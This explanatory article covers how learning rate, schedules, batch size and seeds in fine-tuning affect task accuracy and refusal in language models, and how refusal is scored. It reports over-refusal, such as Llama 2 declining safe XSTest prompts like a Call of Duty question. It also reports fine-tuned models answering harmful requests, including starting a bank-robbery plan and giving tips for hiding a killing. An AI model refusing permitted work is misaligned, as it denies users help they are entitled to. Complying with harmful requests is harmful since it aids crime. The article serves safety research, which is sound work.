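# How the learning rate, its schedule and warm-up affect accuracy and refusal in fine-tuned language models

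## Fine-tuning, learning rates and refusal: the background

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained language model on a smaller dataset, usually to make it better at one kind of work. It often starts from an aligned model, a chat model that its developers have trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new data are harmless. How much they weaken depends partly on the data and partly on the size of the training steps, which the learning rate controls.

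In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with eight billion weights, for instructions on robbing a bank. It answered, "I can't fulfill that request." They then trained it for 200 steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers used to improve how models follow instructions. When asked about the bank again, the trained model began to give a plan. Another copy of the original model, also trained for 200 steps but on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, still refused. Cao and colleagues measured the change in refusal but not the gain in skill.

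Both copies had the same learning-rate settings: a peak of 2×10⁻⁴, a short warm-up to reach it, and a cosine-shaped decay afterwards.

### Where refusals come from

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus, but not to refuse requests, so developers add refusals later. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) names instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as the two most common methods. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with the answers its developers want, including refusals of harmful requests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns people's judgements of the model's answers into a reward and trains the model to give answers with higher rewards. Meta used both methods for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

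Training recipes vary between models. According to Cao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 went through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The smaller Qwen3 models learned by distillation, which means imitating larger models. In every case, refusal behaviour is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities. A provider can put a separate filter in front of the model, but the model itself contains no list of forbidden requests that later training would leave unchanged.

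### The loss

In supervised fine-tuning each example is a prompt $x$ with a target answer $y$, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the correct ones:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

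Here $\theta$ denotes the trainable weights, $|y|$ the number of tokens in the answer, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. A correct token with probability 0.9 contributes about 0.11 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6, so the correct tokens to which the model assigns low probability influence training most. The sum covers only the answer, so the model uses the prompt as context but isn't trained to predict it (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*).

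Qi and colleagues write the same objective as a search for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the aligned model's weights that makes the new answers as likely as possible. The objective has no term for refusal, so if the dataset contains no harmful requests, a model that still refuses them and a model that answers them can have exactly the same loss.

### One update of the weights

Training lowers the loss through many small changes. The gradient $g_t$ gives, for each weight, the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Plain gradient descent moves each weight against its slope,

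$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

and the learning rate $\eta_t$ is the multiplier that turns a slope into a distance. A slope ten times as steep gives a step ten times as long.

The largest safe learning rate $\eta$ depends on how sharply the loss curves. Take a single weight with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. The slope is $h\theta$, so each update multiplies the weight by $1-\eta h$. If $\eta = 1/h$, the weight reaches the minimum in one step. If $\eta$ is above $2/h$, each step overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it than it started, so the loss grows. More generally, the best rate varies inversely with the sharpest curvature, and *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) uses this result to argue that every fine-tuning method needs its own learning rate search. But this is the curvature of the loss on the new task, so it does not limit changes in behaviour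 that the loss does not measure.

Most fine-tuning of language models uses a different rule, AdamW, which is still the reference point for newer methods in Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Both averages start at zero and would be too small in the early steps, so AdamW rescales them, $\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\hat v_t = v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$, and then updates the weight:

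$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta_t\lambda\,\theta_t$$

The constant $\epsilon$, about 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. The last term is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero and is usually tiny in a short fine-tuning run.

The fraction in the middle cancels out the scale of the gradients. Suppose two weights have slopes of 10 and 0.001, and the learning rate is 2×10⁻⁴. Plain gradient descent would move them by 0.002 and 0.0000002. On AdamW's first step, $\hat m_1 = g_1$ and $\hat v_1 = g_1^2$, so the fraction is $g_1/|g_1|$, which is plus or minus one, and both weights move by 0.0002. Later in the run, multiplying every gradient by 100 would still multiply both the top and bottom of the fraction by 100, leaving it unchanged.

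The fraction depends on how consistent the gradient is. If a weight's gradient keeps the same sign from step to step, the fraction stays near one. If the sign keeps flipping, $\hat m_t$ averages out towards zero while $\hat v_t$ does not, and the weight barely moves. With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the fraction can briefly reach about 3 when a large gradient follows a long run of small ones. Otherwise, the learning rate is a fair guide to how far a weight can move in one step. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, relies on the same rule of thumb. A dataset that the model already fits well produces small gradients, but under AdamW these do not by themselves mean small steps.

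### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning applies the update to every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a correction beside them. Where the aligned model has a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the LoRA model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank $r$ is small. For a square matrix 4,096 wide, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, and LoRA with rank 16 adjusts 131,072, less than one per cent as many. $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at small random values, so before the first step the model behaves exactly like the aligned one. In the bank-robbery case, Cao and colleagues used rank 16 and $\alpha = 32$, on the matrices of the attention layers only.

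LoRA normally runs at a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues set 2×10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2×10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. Both values fall within the typical ranges that Roitman lists: 1×10⁻⁴ to 3×10⁻⁴ for LoRA, and 1×10⁻⁵ to 2×10⁻⁵ for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods at different learning rates but keeps the other training settings constant. The rates differ partly because LoRA changes the model through the product $BA$. Any change in $B$ is multiplied by $A$, whose entries start out small, around 1/64 for a matrix of that width, and a change in $A$ has no effect while $B$ is zero. LoRA therefore needs larger steps in $A$ and $B$ to change the model by a comparable amount.

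That explains why the best rate is higher for LoRA, but not by how much. Thinking Machines Lab searched for the best rate on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found it about ten times higher for LoRA, perhaps fifteen times in runs of under about 100 steps, where $B$ has had little time to grow. They say they have no adequate theory of this ratio. Their attempt at one predicts that it equals the model's width divided by $2\alpha$, which is 64 for Llama-3.1-8B with $\alpha = 32$.

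The ratio between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning is not always ten. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts the best LoRA rate near 10⁻³ for models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights and the best full fine-tuning rate near 3×10⁻⁵, a ratio of about 33. In the theory in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026), the best LoRA rate depends on the initial values of $A$ and $B$ and on the scaling factor, and under one such choice the two methods may share the same best rate. A rate such as 2×10⁻⁴ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method, since it is ordinary for LoRA but ten times the usual value for full fine-tuning. These searches for supervised training also choose the best rate by loss, and loss on ordinary data does not measure refusal.

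### The schedule

The learning rate rarely stays the same throughout a run. Most runs begin with a warm-up, during which it climbs in a straight line to its peak $\eta_{\max}$ over the first $T_w$ steps:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\max}\,\frac{t}{T_w} \qquad (t \le T_w)$$

After that, one of three rules usually applies until the last step, $T$. A constant schedule keeps $\eta_t = \eta_{\max}$. A linear schedule falls in a straight line to zero:

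$$\eta_t = \eta_{\max}\,\frac{T-t}{T-T_w}$$

A cosine schedule falls slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, towards a final value $\eta_{\min}$:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,(t-T_w)}{T-T_w}\right)$$

Cao and colleagues' LoRA recipe makes a convenient example. It has 200 steps, a peak of 2×10⁻⁴ and a 3 per cent warm-up, which is 6 steps. The decay takes the remaining 194, so its midpoint falls at step 103. There the cosine is zero and the rate is back to 1×10⁻⁴, half the peak, if the final value is zero. (Roitman gives a tenth of the peak as a typical final value, which would make the midpoint 1.1×10⁻⁴.)

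| Step | Constant | Linear | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (mid warm-up) | 1.00×10⁻⁴ | 1.00×10⁻⁴ | 1.00×10⁻⁴ |
| 6 (peak) | 2.00×10⁻⁴ | 2.00×10⁻⁴ | 2.00×10⁻⁴ |
| 54 | 2.00×10⁻⁴ | 1.51×10⁻⁴ | 1.71×10⁻⁴ |
| 103 (mid decay) | 2.00×10⁻⁴ | 1.00×10⁻⁴ | 1.00×10⁻⁴ |
| 152 | 2.00×10⁻⁴ | 0.49×10⁻⁴ | 0.29×10⁻⁴ |
| 200 | 2.00×10⁻⁴ | 0 | 0 |

AdamW moves a weight by at most roughly one learning rate per step, so the sum of the learning rates over a run gives a rough ceiling on how far a weight can move. The sum is 0.020 for the cosine and linear schedules and just under 0.040 for the constant schedule. Two runs with the same peak learning rate can therefore differ by a factor of two in how far their weights can move.

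The linear and cosine formulas both contain $T$, so the run's length must be set in advance. A cosine run stopped at step 100 of 200 ends with its learning rate at about half the peak, so it differs from a finished 100-step run.

*Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for warm-up, which is that a gradual start steadies the early phase and lets the model tolerate a higher peak learning rate. Without warm-up, AdamW's first step is one full learning rate, as worked out above, because the rescaling of $v_t$ cancels against the size of $v_t$ itself. Roitman's textbook points to this rescaling but wrongly concludes that the very first steps would be much too small. The problem is closer to the opposite, since every trainable weight with a non-zero gradient moves by the full peak rate in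 a direction set by a single batch. These opening steps also matter for refusal, which can weaken early in a run.

### Batches, epochs and seeds

Computing the gradient over a whole dataset at every step would be wasteful, so each step averages the gradients of a small group of examples, called a batch. When a large batch does not fit in memory, gradient accumulation gives the same effect by combining the gradients of several smaller batches before updating the weights. Four batches of 8, for example, make one step with an effective batch size of 32, and the learning rate schedule advances once for all four.

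An epoch is one pass through the dataset. For a fixed number of epochs, the batch size sets the number of steps:

$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{epochs}\times\text{examples}}{\text{batch size}}$$

Comparing batch sizes at a fixed number of epochs also means comparing different numbers of steps. One epoch over 1,600 examples takes 200 steps at batch size 8, 50 at batch size 32 and 13 at batch size 128, where the last batch is half full. If the peak rate is unchanged, the run at batch size 32 can move the weights only about a quarter as far in total as the run at batch size 8, and a 3 per cent warm-up lasts 1.5 steps.

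A larger batch also tends to make each AdamW step somewhat longer, because the gradient is less noisy and keeps its sign more often. It spreads AdamW's running averages over more examples, because their length is set in steps. Xu puts the memory of such an average at about $1/(1-\beta)$ steps. For $\beta_1 = 0.9$ that is 10 steps, or 80 examples at batch size 8 and 1,280 at batch size 128. For $\beta_2 = 0.999$ it is 1,000 steps, five times the length of the Alpaca run. In a run that short, $\hat v_t$ is close to a plain average of all the squared gradients so far, so a burst of large gradients at the start keeps shortening the steps until the end.

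The seed is a number that determines a run's random choices, including the order of the examples and the starting values of $A$. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights and may differ in which requests they refuse. With a single run at each learning rate, researchers cannot separate the effect of the rate from random variation between runs. Cao and colleagues repeated each combination of model and dataset with three seeds, and Alderete and colleagues used up to 15 per configuration.

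## What counts as a divergence between accuracy and refusal

A fine-tuning run changes how well the model does the new task and how often it answers harmful requests. Let $A_0$ be the aligned model's task accuracy, the share of correct answers on held-out examples of the task. Let $H_0$ be its harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that it answers instead of refusing. After a run with training settings $s$, the same tests give $A(s)$ and $H(s)$, and the changes are

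$$\Delta A(s) = A(s) - A_0, \qquad \Delta H(s) = H(s) - H_0$$

One run cannot show that its learning rate caused a large $\Delta H$. That takes two runs on the same model and the same data that differ in one training setting. They show a divergence if task accuracy comes out about equal while harmful compliance differs by more than run-to-run noise:

$$|A(s_1) - A(s_2)| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |H(s_1) - H(s_2)| > \text{noise}$$

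Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest accuracy gap that still counts as equal, and the noise is the gap that a change of seed alone could produce. The bank-robbery case does not qualify, because Cao and colleagues trained the two models on different data with the same settings.

The aligned model's scores cancel out of both comparisons, but a reader still needs them to interpret the results. A 10-point gap in harmful compliance can mean that one run weakened refusal and the other did not change it, or that both runs made the model refuse more, by different amounts.

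Suppose, with invented numbers, that three seeds at a low peak learning rate end with harmful compliance of 6, 8 and 10 per cent, and three seeds at a higher peak end with 20, 25 and 30. The means are 8 and 25, and the standard deviations are 2 and 5. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2^2/3 + 5^2/3} \approx 3.1$ points, so the 17-point gap is about 5.5 times its standard error. If mean accuracy is 70 per cent at the low peak and 71 per cent at the higher one, this counts as a divergence. If the higher peak had instead given harmful compliance of 5, 15 and 25 per cent, the gap would be 7 points with a standard error of 5.9, which is too uncertain to distinguish from noise.

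In experiments by Cao and colleagues, three seeds of the same model and dataset differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. They describe refusal as weakened when harmful compliance rises by at least 10 points over the aligned model. In 4 of their 40 model-dataset pairs, some seeds met that threshold and others did not.

Accuracy needs a margin too. A model that gets 86 per cent right on a test of 389 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.86 \times 0.14/389}$, or about 1.8 points, so a one-point gap on such a test is weak evidence of a real difference. With a small test and few seeds, runs that do differ can also easily show no significant difference. It is therefore safer to fix the margin $\varepsilon$ beforehand, at 2 points for instance, than to infer equality from a non-significant result.

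### Forgetting, collapse and over-refusal

Other changes can produce the same pair of numbers as a divergence in refusal. All the percentages in this table are invented. Each of the last four rows shows a possible result of changing one setting of the reference run.

| | Task accuracy | Harmful compliance, as scored | Accuracy on other tests | Incoherent answers to harmful requests | Over-refusal |
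|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 50 | 4 | 65 | 0 | 6 |
| Reference run | 70 | 8 | 64 | 0 | 6 |
| Divergence | 71 | 25 | 64 | 1 | 5 |
| General forgetting | 71 | 25 | 47 | 2 | 5 |
| Collapse | 71 | 25 | 41 | 80 | 2 |
| Over-refusal | 71 | 1 | 64 | 0 | 48 |

Anyone who sees only the first two columns will take all four for the same kind of event.

In general forgetting, the model loses a broad range of abilities, including refusal. Its accuracy holds up only on the task in the training data, so its greater compliance with harmful requests is part of wider damage. Testing an unrelated skill reveals this. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports such a test for models fine-tuned on narrow datasets. Most lost nothing on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the model trained on insecure code lost 16 points and one trained on "reward hacks" lost 20. Those two also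 contradicted themselves most when asked the same question repeatedly. Their loss of skill makes that result harder to interpret.

Collapse means that the model no longer writes coherent answers to the harmful requests, so it neither refuses nor complies. In the invented row, 80 per cent of the answers are incoherent, so at most 20 per cent can be real compliance, and the scored 25 per cent must include some incoherent answers. Cao and colleagues guard against this by giving their judge models four labels: refusal, deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative without the requested help), compliance and incoherent text. Only compliance counts towards their rate.

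A model that over-refuses looks safe but also turns down harmless requests. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out that a model that refuses everything is harmless but useless. They wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about killing a Python process, and 200 unsafe counterparts. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38 per cent of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22 per cent. For example, it would not explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty.

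Training can reduce unsafe answers while increasing refusals of safe prompts. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B on everyday instructions mixed with 4,000 safety prompts. On one set of harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 65.5 to 34.3 per cent, but refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 6.0 to 59.6 per cent. Much of the apparent gain in safety may therefore come from a general reluctance to answer.

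Over-refusal may also need a wider noise margin than harmful compliance. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds of several training recipes for Qwen3-8B. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe answers to harmful requests and 8.0 points for over-refusal on XSTest.

### How researchers score a refusal

A typical test has hundreds of requests and many trained models, so researchers usually automate the scoring. They use four main methods.

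Keyword matching searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "for ethical reasons" and counts every answer without one as compliance. It takes very little compute and always gives the same result for the same answers. But it can misclassify an answer when a model refuses in other words, or apologises and then helps anyway. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) switched to GPT-4 for scoring after its phrase list missed some of the ways the models refused. Fine-tuning makes this problem worse because it can change a model's phrasing as well as its willingness to answer.

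A compliance classifier is a model trained on human labels to decide whether an answer helps with the request. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a set of 440 unsafe instructions, uses a Mistral model with seven billion weights, fine-tuned on 2,640 labelled answers. An answer counts as compliance if it contains substantial content that directly assists with the request, even if it opens with an apology. An answer that opens with "Sure, here is my response" but then gives nothing useful counts as refusal.

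A harmfulness classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 checks whether a response contains dangerous content, so it labels a harmless answer to a harmful request as safe. It also labels needless refusals as safe, so it cannot measure over-refusal. When Nguyen and colleagues tested one fine-tuned Gemma model on XSTest's safe prompts, they measured an over-refusal rate of 36.0 per cent with keyword matching and 0.0 per cent with Llama Guard 3.

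The remaining method is to describe the labels in a prompt and ask a general model to choose one. This is flexible, but the result depends on the wording. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve versions of a judging prompt, all with the same definition of harm, and had it score the same answers with each one. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent, while GPT-4.1's share varied by 2.1 points. Scores varied most on copyright requests, by 39.6 points, and were the same under every prompt for harassment requests. Zhang had no human labels to check which wording was right. Using one prompt for every run keeps changes in wording from affecting a comparison of learning rates, though the size of any gap may still depend on the prompt chosen.

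The table shows how the same answer to a harmful request is classified under each definition. The last column assumes a judge that must label the answer as refusal, partial or compliance.

| Answer | Keyword matching | Compliance classifier | Harmfulness classifier | General model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Refusal | Refusal | Safe | Refusal |
| An apology, then usable help | Refusal | Compliance | Unsafe | Partial or compliance |
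| "FALSE" | Compliance | Refusal | Should be safe | No label fits |
| General safety information, with no usable help | Compliance | Refusal | Safe | Partial or refusal |

Two of these rows have real counterparts. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) prints answers from Llama-3.1-8B to a user who asks for help hiding evidence of a killing. The aligned model began by declining and then gave tips. After training on true-or-false questions, it replied "FALSE". Llama Guard 3 labelled both answers unsafe. Keyword matching would count the first as a refusal and the second as compliance, although only the first gave the user any help.

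Researchers usually check an automatic scorer against people, or against another scorer, with Cohen's kappa. It corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that two scorers would reach by chance if each kept its own overall mix of labels:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Correcting for chance agreement matters because most answers to harmful requests are refusals. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same 35,005 answers as refusal, partial or compliance. Their labels matched on 89.1 per cent of the answers, but chance alone would give about 71 per cent, so kappa is 0.62. Llama labelled 5.6 per cent of the answers as compliance and Claude 8.3 per cent. If partial answers also count as compliance, the figures rise to 13.0 and 19.6 per cent. The harmful compliance rate for the same answers therefore ranges from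 5.6 to 19.6 per cent, depending on the judge and on whether partial answers count as compliance.

*SORRY-Bench* reports a kappa against human labels of 0.81 for its own classifier, 0.79 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for the safety classifier WildGuard, 0.39 for Llama Guard 2 and 0.37 for keyword matching. Keyword matching does much better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where it reaches 0.80 and WildGuard reaches 0.93 on answers to XSTest, probably because the tests measure different things. The XSTest comparison considers only whether an answer is a refusal, and it leaves out the answers on which the human annotators disagreed. The labels in *SORRY-Bench* depend on whether the answer gives real help, and some of its prompts are translated or encoded, which can make a model produce nonsense. Nonsense contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as compliance,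 and it would make the same error with a collapsed model.

### Models that answer harmful requests with one letter

Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured accuracy and safety together, which few earlier studies of fine-tuning had done. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen chat models, with between one and eight billion weights. The five datasets were Alpaca (everyday instructions), GSM8K (mathematics), ARC (multiple-choice science questions), BoolQ (true-or-false questions) and a set of science questions with worked reasoning. They trained each model on each dataset with four LoRA settings, which combined a rank of 16 or 64 with training on either two of the attention matrices or all linear layers. This gave 80 runs of five epochs each.

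They tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections, scoring the answers mainly with Llama Guard 3 and using the *SORRY-Bench* classifier for comparison. They also measured each answer's perplexity under GPT-2, an older model. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, and it rises as GPT-2 assigns the answer a lower probability. High perplexity suggests incoherent text. They used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so their results cannot show whether a model that looked safer had begun to refuse harmless prompts.

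The learning rate was 2×10⁻⁴ in every run, with a linear decay and a warm-up over the first 5 per cent of steps. Since Vishnubhotla and colleagues never varied these settings, their results say nothing direct about the effect of the learning rate. They do show how easily the measurement can go wrong. (Another setting did vary a little: the effective batch size was 16, but they sometimes cut it to 8 or 4 to save memory, which means more steps per epoch.)

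Training on ARC raised the four-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 78.2 to 86.9 per cent and its harmfulness score from 27.0 to 48.7 per cent. The larger Qwen model's harmfulness score rose from 6.8 to 35.8 per cent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the classifier, Llama Guard, was mistaking a lack of capability for a lack of safety. The correct answer to every ARC question is a single letter, and the models had learned to reply that way to everything, including harmful requests. Llama Guard labelled many of these one-letter replies unsafe, probably because they look nothing like the conversations it was trained on.

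This mistake can produce what looks like a very large divergence. They also tested SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the weight changes after LoRA training to protect the model's safety behaviour. The most accurate SafeLoRA version of the smaller Qwen model answered 85.9 per cent of the 389 ARC questions correctly, about four fewer than ordinary LoRA. Its harmfulness score was 5.8 per cent, against 48.7 for ordinary LoRA. Accuracy is nearly equal and harmfulness differs by 43 points, but SafeLoRA also reduced the incoherence, so much of the gap may come from misread one-letter replies. A higher learning rate could plausibly make the model start giving one-letter replies sooner, and a study that relied on Llama Guard alone would then report what was mainly collapse as a divergence in refusal.

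The two scorers also disagreed about coherent answers. After training on Alpaca, where long answers make collapse unlikely, compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because models often gave safe answers that were not refusals. For the smallest Llama model, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall. The first measure shows a model becoming safer with more training, and the second shows it refusing less. Both may be right. (Harmfulness fell in later epochs for most of the other models too.)

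Even with the same scorer, changing the prompts could reverse the result. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B had a harmfulness rate well below the aligned model's on the *SORRY-Bench* prompts, but above it on 500 prompts selected for clearly harmful intent. Whether fine-tuning on mathematics made this model safer therefore depends on the test used.

### Seeds and sampling temperature

Some of the variation comes from randomness in training and some from randomness in generating the answers. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) set out to measure both in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 with LoRA on Alpaca and Dolly, two datasets of instructions with answers, using 14,624 examples from each. They used five seeds for each model and dataset and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, which gave 100 checkpoints.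 A further test with self-generated answers brought the total to 150. They scored the answers to the 440 *SORRY-Bench* prompts with the benchmark's own classifier.

The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pre-trained versions, which have had no instruction tuning. If the experiments used those versions, part of the rise in harmful compliance may come simply from the models learning to follow instructions. The findings on noise do not depend on which versions were used.

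The largest seed effect appeared in Llama trained on Dolly. After four epochs, the model complied with 73 per cent of harmful requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440.

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one. Fraser and colleagues compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The higher temperature always raised the Llama models' average harmful compliance, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run at each temperature could have found the opposite. They saw no clear effect for the Mistral models. When they tested the same model five times at 0.7, the results generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. One fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user for requesting abuse of foreign students in one attempt and wrote the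 abuse in another.

Refusal also varies between runs in models that have had no further fine-tuning. Larsen put 876 harmful prompts to four chat models with 20 combinations of temperature and sampling seed. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of the prompts changed label at least once. Across five seeds, an average of 7.8 per cent changed at temperature 0 and 19.4 per cent at temperature 1.0. Some of the changes at temperature 0 came from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical answers. These figures overstate the noise in overall harmful compliance, since a prompt that flips to compliance can offset one that flips to refusal. They matter more for claims about particular requests, including the one about the bank robbery.

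Fraser and colleagues did not measure task accuracy, so their experiments cannot show a divergence either. They kept the learning rate at 2×10⁻⁵, a tenth of the rate Vishnubhotla and colleagues used for LoRA, and list the learning rate among the settings that still need testing.

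## The peak learning rate: what the experiments found

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca at two learning rates and four batch sizes, in what seems to be the first comparison of its kind. They removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca beforehand, leaving about 50,000. Each run updated all the weights for one epoch. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table shows the percentage of answers that scored 5. Before fine-tuning, the model gave one such answer (0.3 per cent).

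| Batch size | Approximate steps in the epoch | Full compliance at 2×10⁻⁵ | Full compliance at 5×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,125 | 23.6 | 46.4 |
| 32 | 1,563 | 20.6 | 37.9 |
| 64 | 782 | 15.8 | 31.5 |
| 128 | 391 | 16.1 | 34.2 |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled full compliance. Qi and colleagues report one result per setting, with no spread across seeds, so small differences mean little (15.8 and 16.1 per cent differ by one answer). The doubling is much larger, and it appears at all four batch sizes.

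Smaller batches were also associated with more compliance, but they meant more updates, so the harm could come from either the noisier gradients or the extra updates.

The number of steps cannot explain the effect of the learning rate, because at each batch size it is the same in both columns. The total distance the weights move may not be the main factor either. If all the runs used the same shape of schedule, the furthest a weight could move in the run at 5×10⁻⁵ with batch size 128 was less than a third of the furthest it could move in the run at 2×10⁻⁵ with batch size 16. Yet the first run complied more often, 34.2 against 23.6 per cent. This suggests that the size of each step matters in its own right, though these distances are only upper limits, and runs with small batches fall further short of them because their gradients are noisier.

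None of this shows a divergence, because Qi and colleagues did not report task performance for these eight runs. The Llama runs at 5×10⁻⁵ may have learned either more or less from Alpaca than the others did. Qi and colleagues scored three fine-tuned models on MT-Bench, in which a judge model grades answers to conversation questions from 1 to 10. But all three were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service let them choose only the number of epochs.

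### Less harmful compliance at a similar MT-Bench score

Fraser and colleagues noted in June 2025 that few researchers had followed this up. Two months later, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argued in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the damage to refusal, and that fine-tuning on harmless data need not cause nearly as much.

They tested four chat models: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B and the three-billion-parameter Phi-3. Their default recipe updated all the weights using AdamW with a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ and 16 examples per step, eight on each of two processors. They then varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of gradient accumulation steps. They gave runs with gentler settings more epochs, so that a low learning rate would not simply mean less learning. They measured harmful compliance by keyword matching on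 AdvBench's 520 harmful instructions, and usefulness by MT-Bench, with GPT-4o as the judge.

The table gives their results for Llama-2. "Tuned" means the best combination of settings they found.

| Training data | Settings | MT-Bench | Harmful compliance (%) | GPT-4o harm score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Default | 4.46 | 15.96 | 1.59 |
| Dolly | Tuned | 4.89 | 4.62 | 1.34 |
| Alpaca | Default | 4.98 | 18.46 | 1.63 |
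| Alpaca | Tuned | 4.67 | 8.08 | 1.34 |

The number of harmful instructions the model answered fell from 83 to 24 on Dolly and from 96 to 42 on Alpaca. The true figures could be higher, because the keyword list counts any answer containing "illegal" or "Hello!" as safe. But scores from GPT-4o moved in the same direction, so the improvement probably isn't just a change of phrasing.

The effect on usefulness is less clear. MT-Bench scores rose by 0.43 on Dolly and fell by 0.31 on Alpaca. But Kim and colleagues report two different MT-Bench scores for default training on Dolly, 4.46 and 3.88, both with the same harmful compliance of 15.96 per cent. If both scores belong to the same model, MT-Bench can shift by 0.58 without any change in training, which is more than either difference in the table. Usefulness seems to have stayed about the same, though MT-Bench is probably too noisy to detect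 a modest loss.

MT-Bench also measures general conversational ability, which the aligned model already had, rather than performance on a newly learned task. Qi and colleagues cite a leaderboard score of 6.27 for the original Llama-2-7b-Chat. The judges differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but scores between 4 and 5 suggest that every run in the table made the model worse at conversation. The experiment therefore compares runs that damaged general quality by similar amounts and refusal by different amounts. It doesn't show whether a gentler run learns a new task equally well.

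Some of the gain from tuning also seems to come from starting with an unusually aggressive default recipe. Qi and colleagues trained the same model on Alpaca at the same learning rate, but with the officially recommended batch size of 128. Their model complied with 5.2 per cent of AdvBench instructions, also scored by keyword matching, compared with 18.46 per cent for Kim and colleagues' default run and 8.08 per cent for their tuned run. The comparison is rough because the two teams' data cleaning and other settings may differ.

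### How much of this is the learning rate?

The tuned models differ from the default ones in several settings at once, so the drop from 15.96 to 4.62 per cent cannot be attributed to the learning rate alone. Kim and colleagues also varied each setting separately for the two Llama models fine-tuned on Dolly. They report that a lower learning rate reduced harmful compliance while MT-Bench scores stayed similar.

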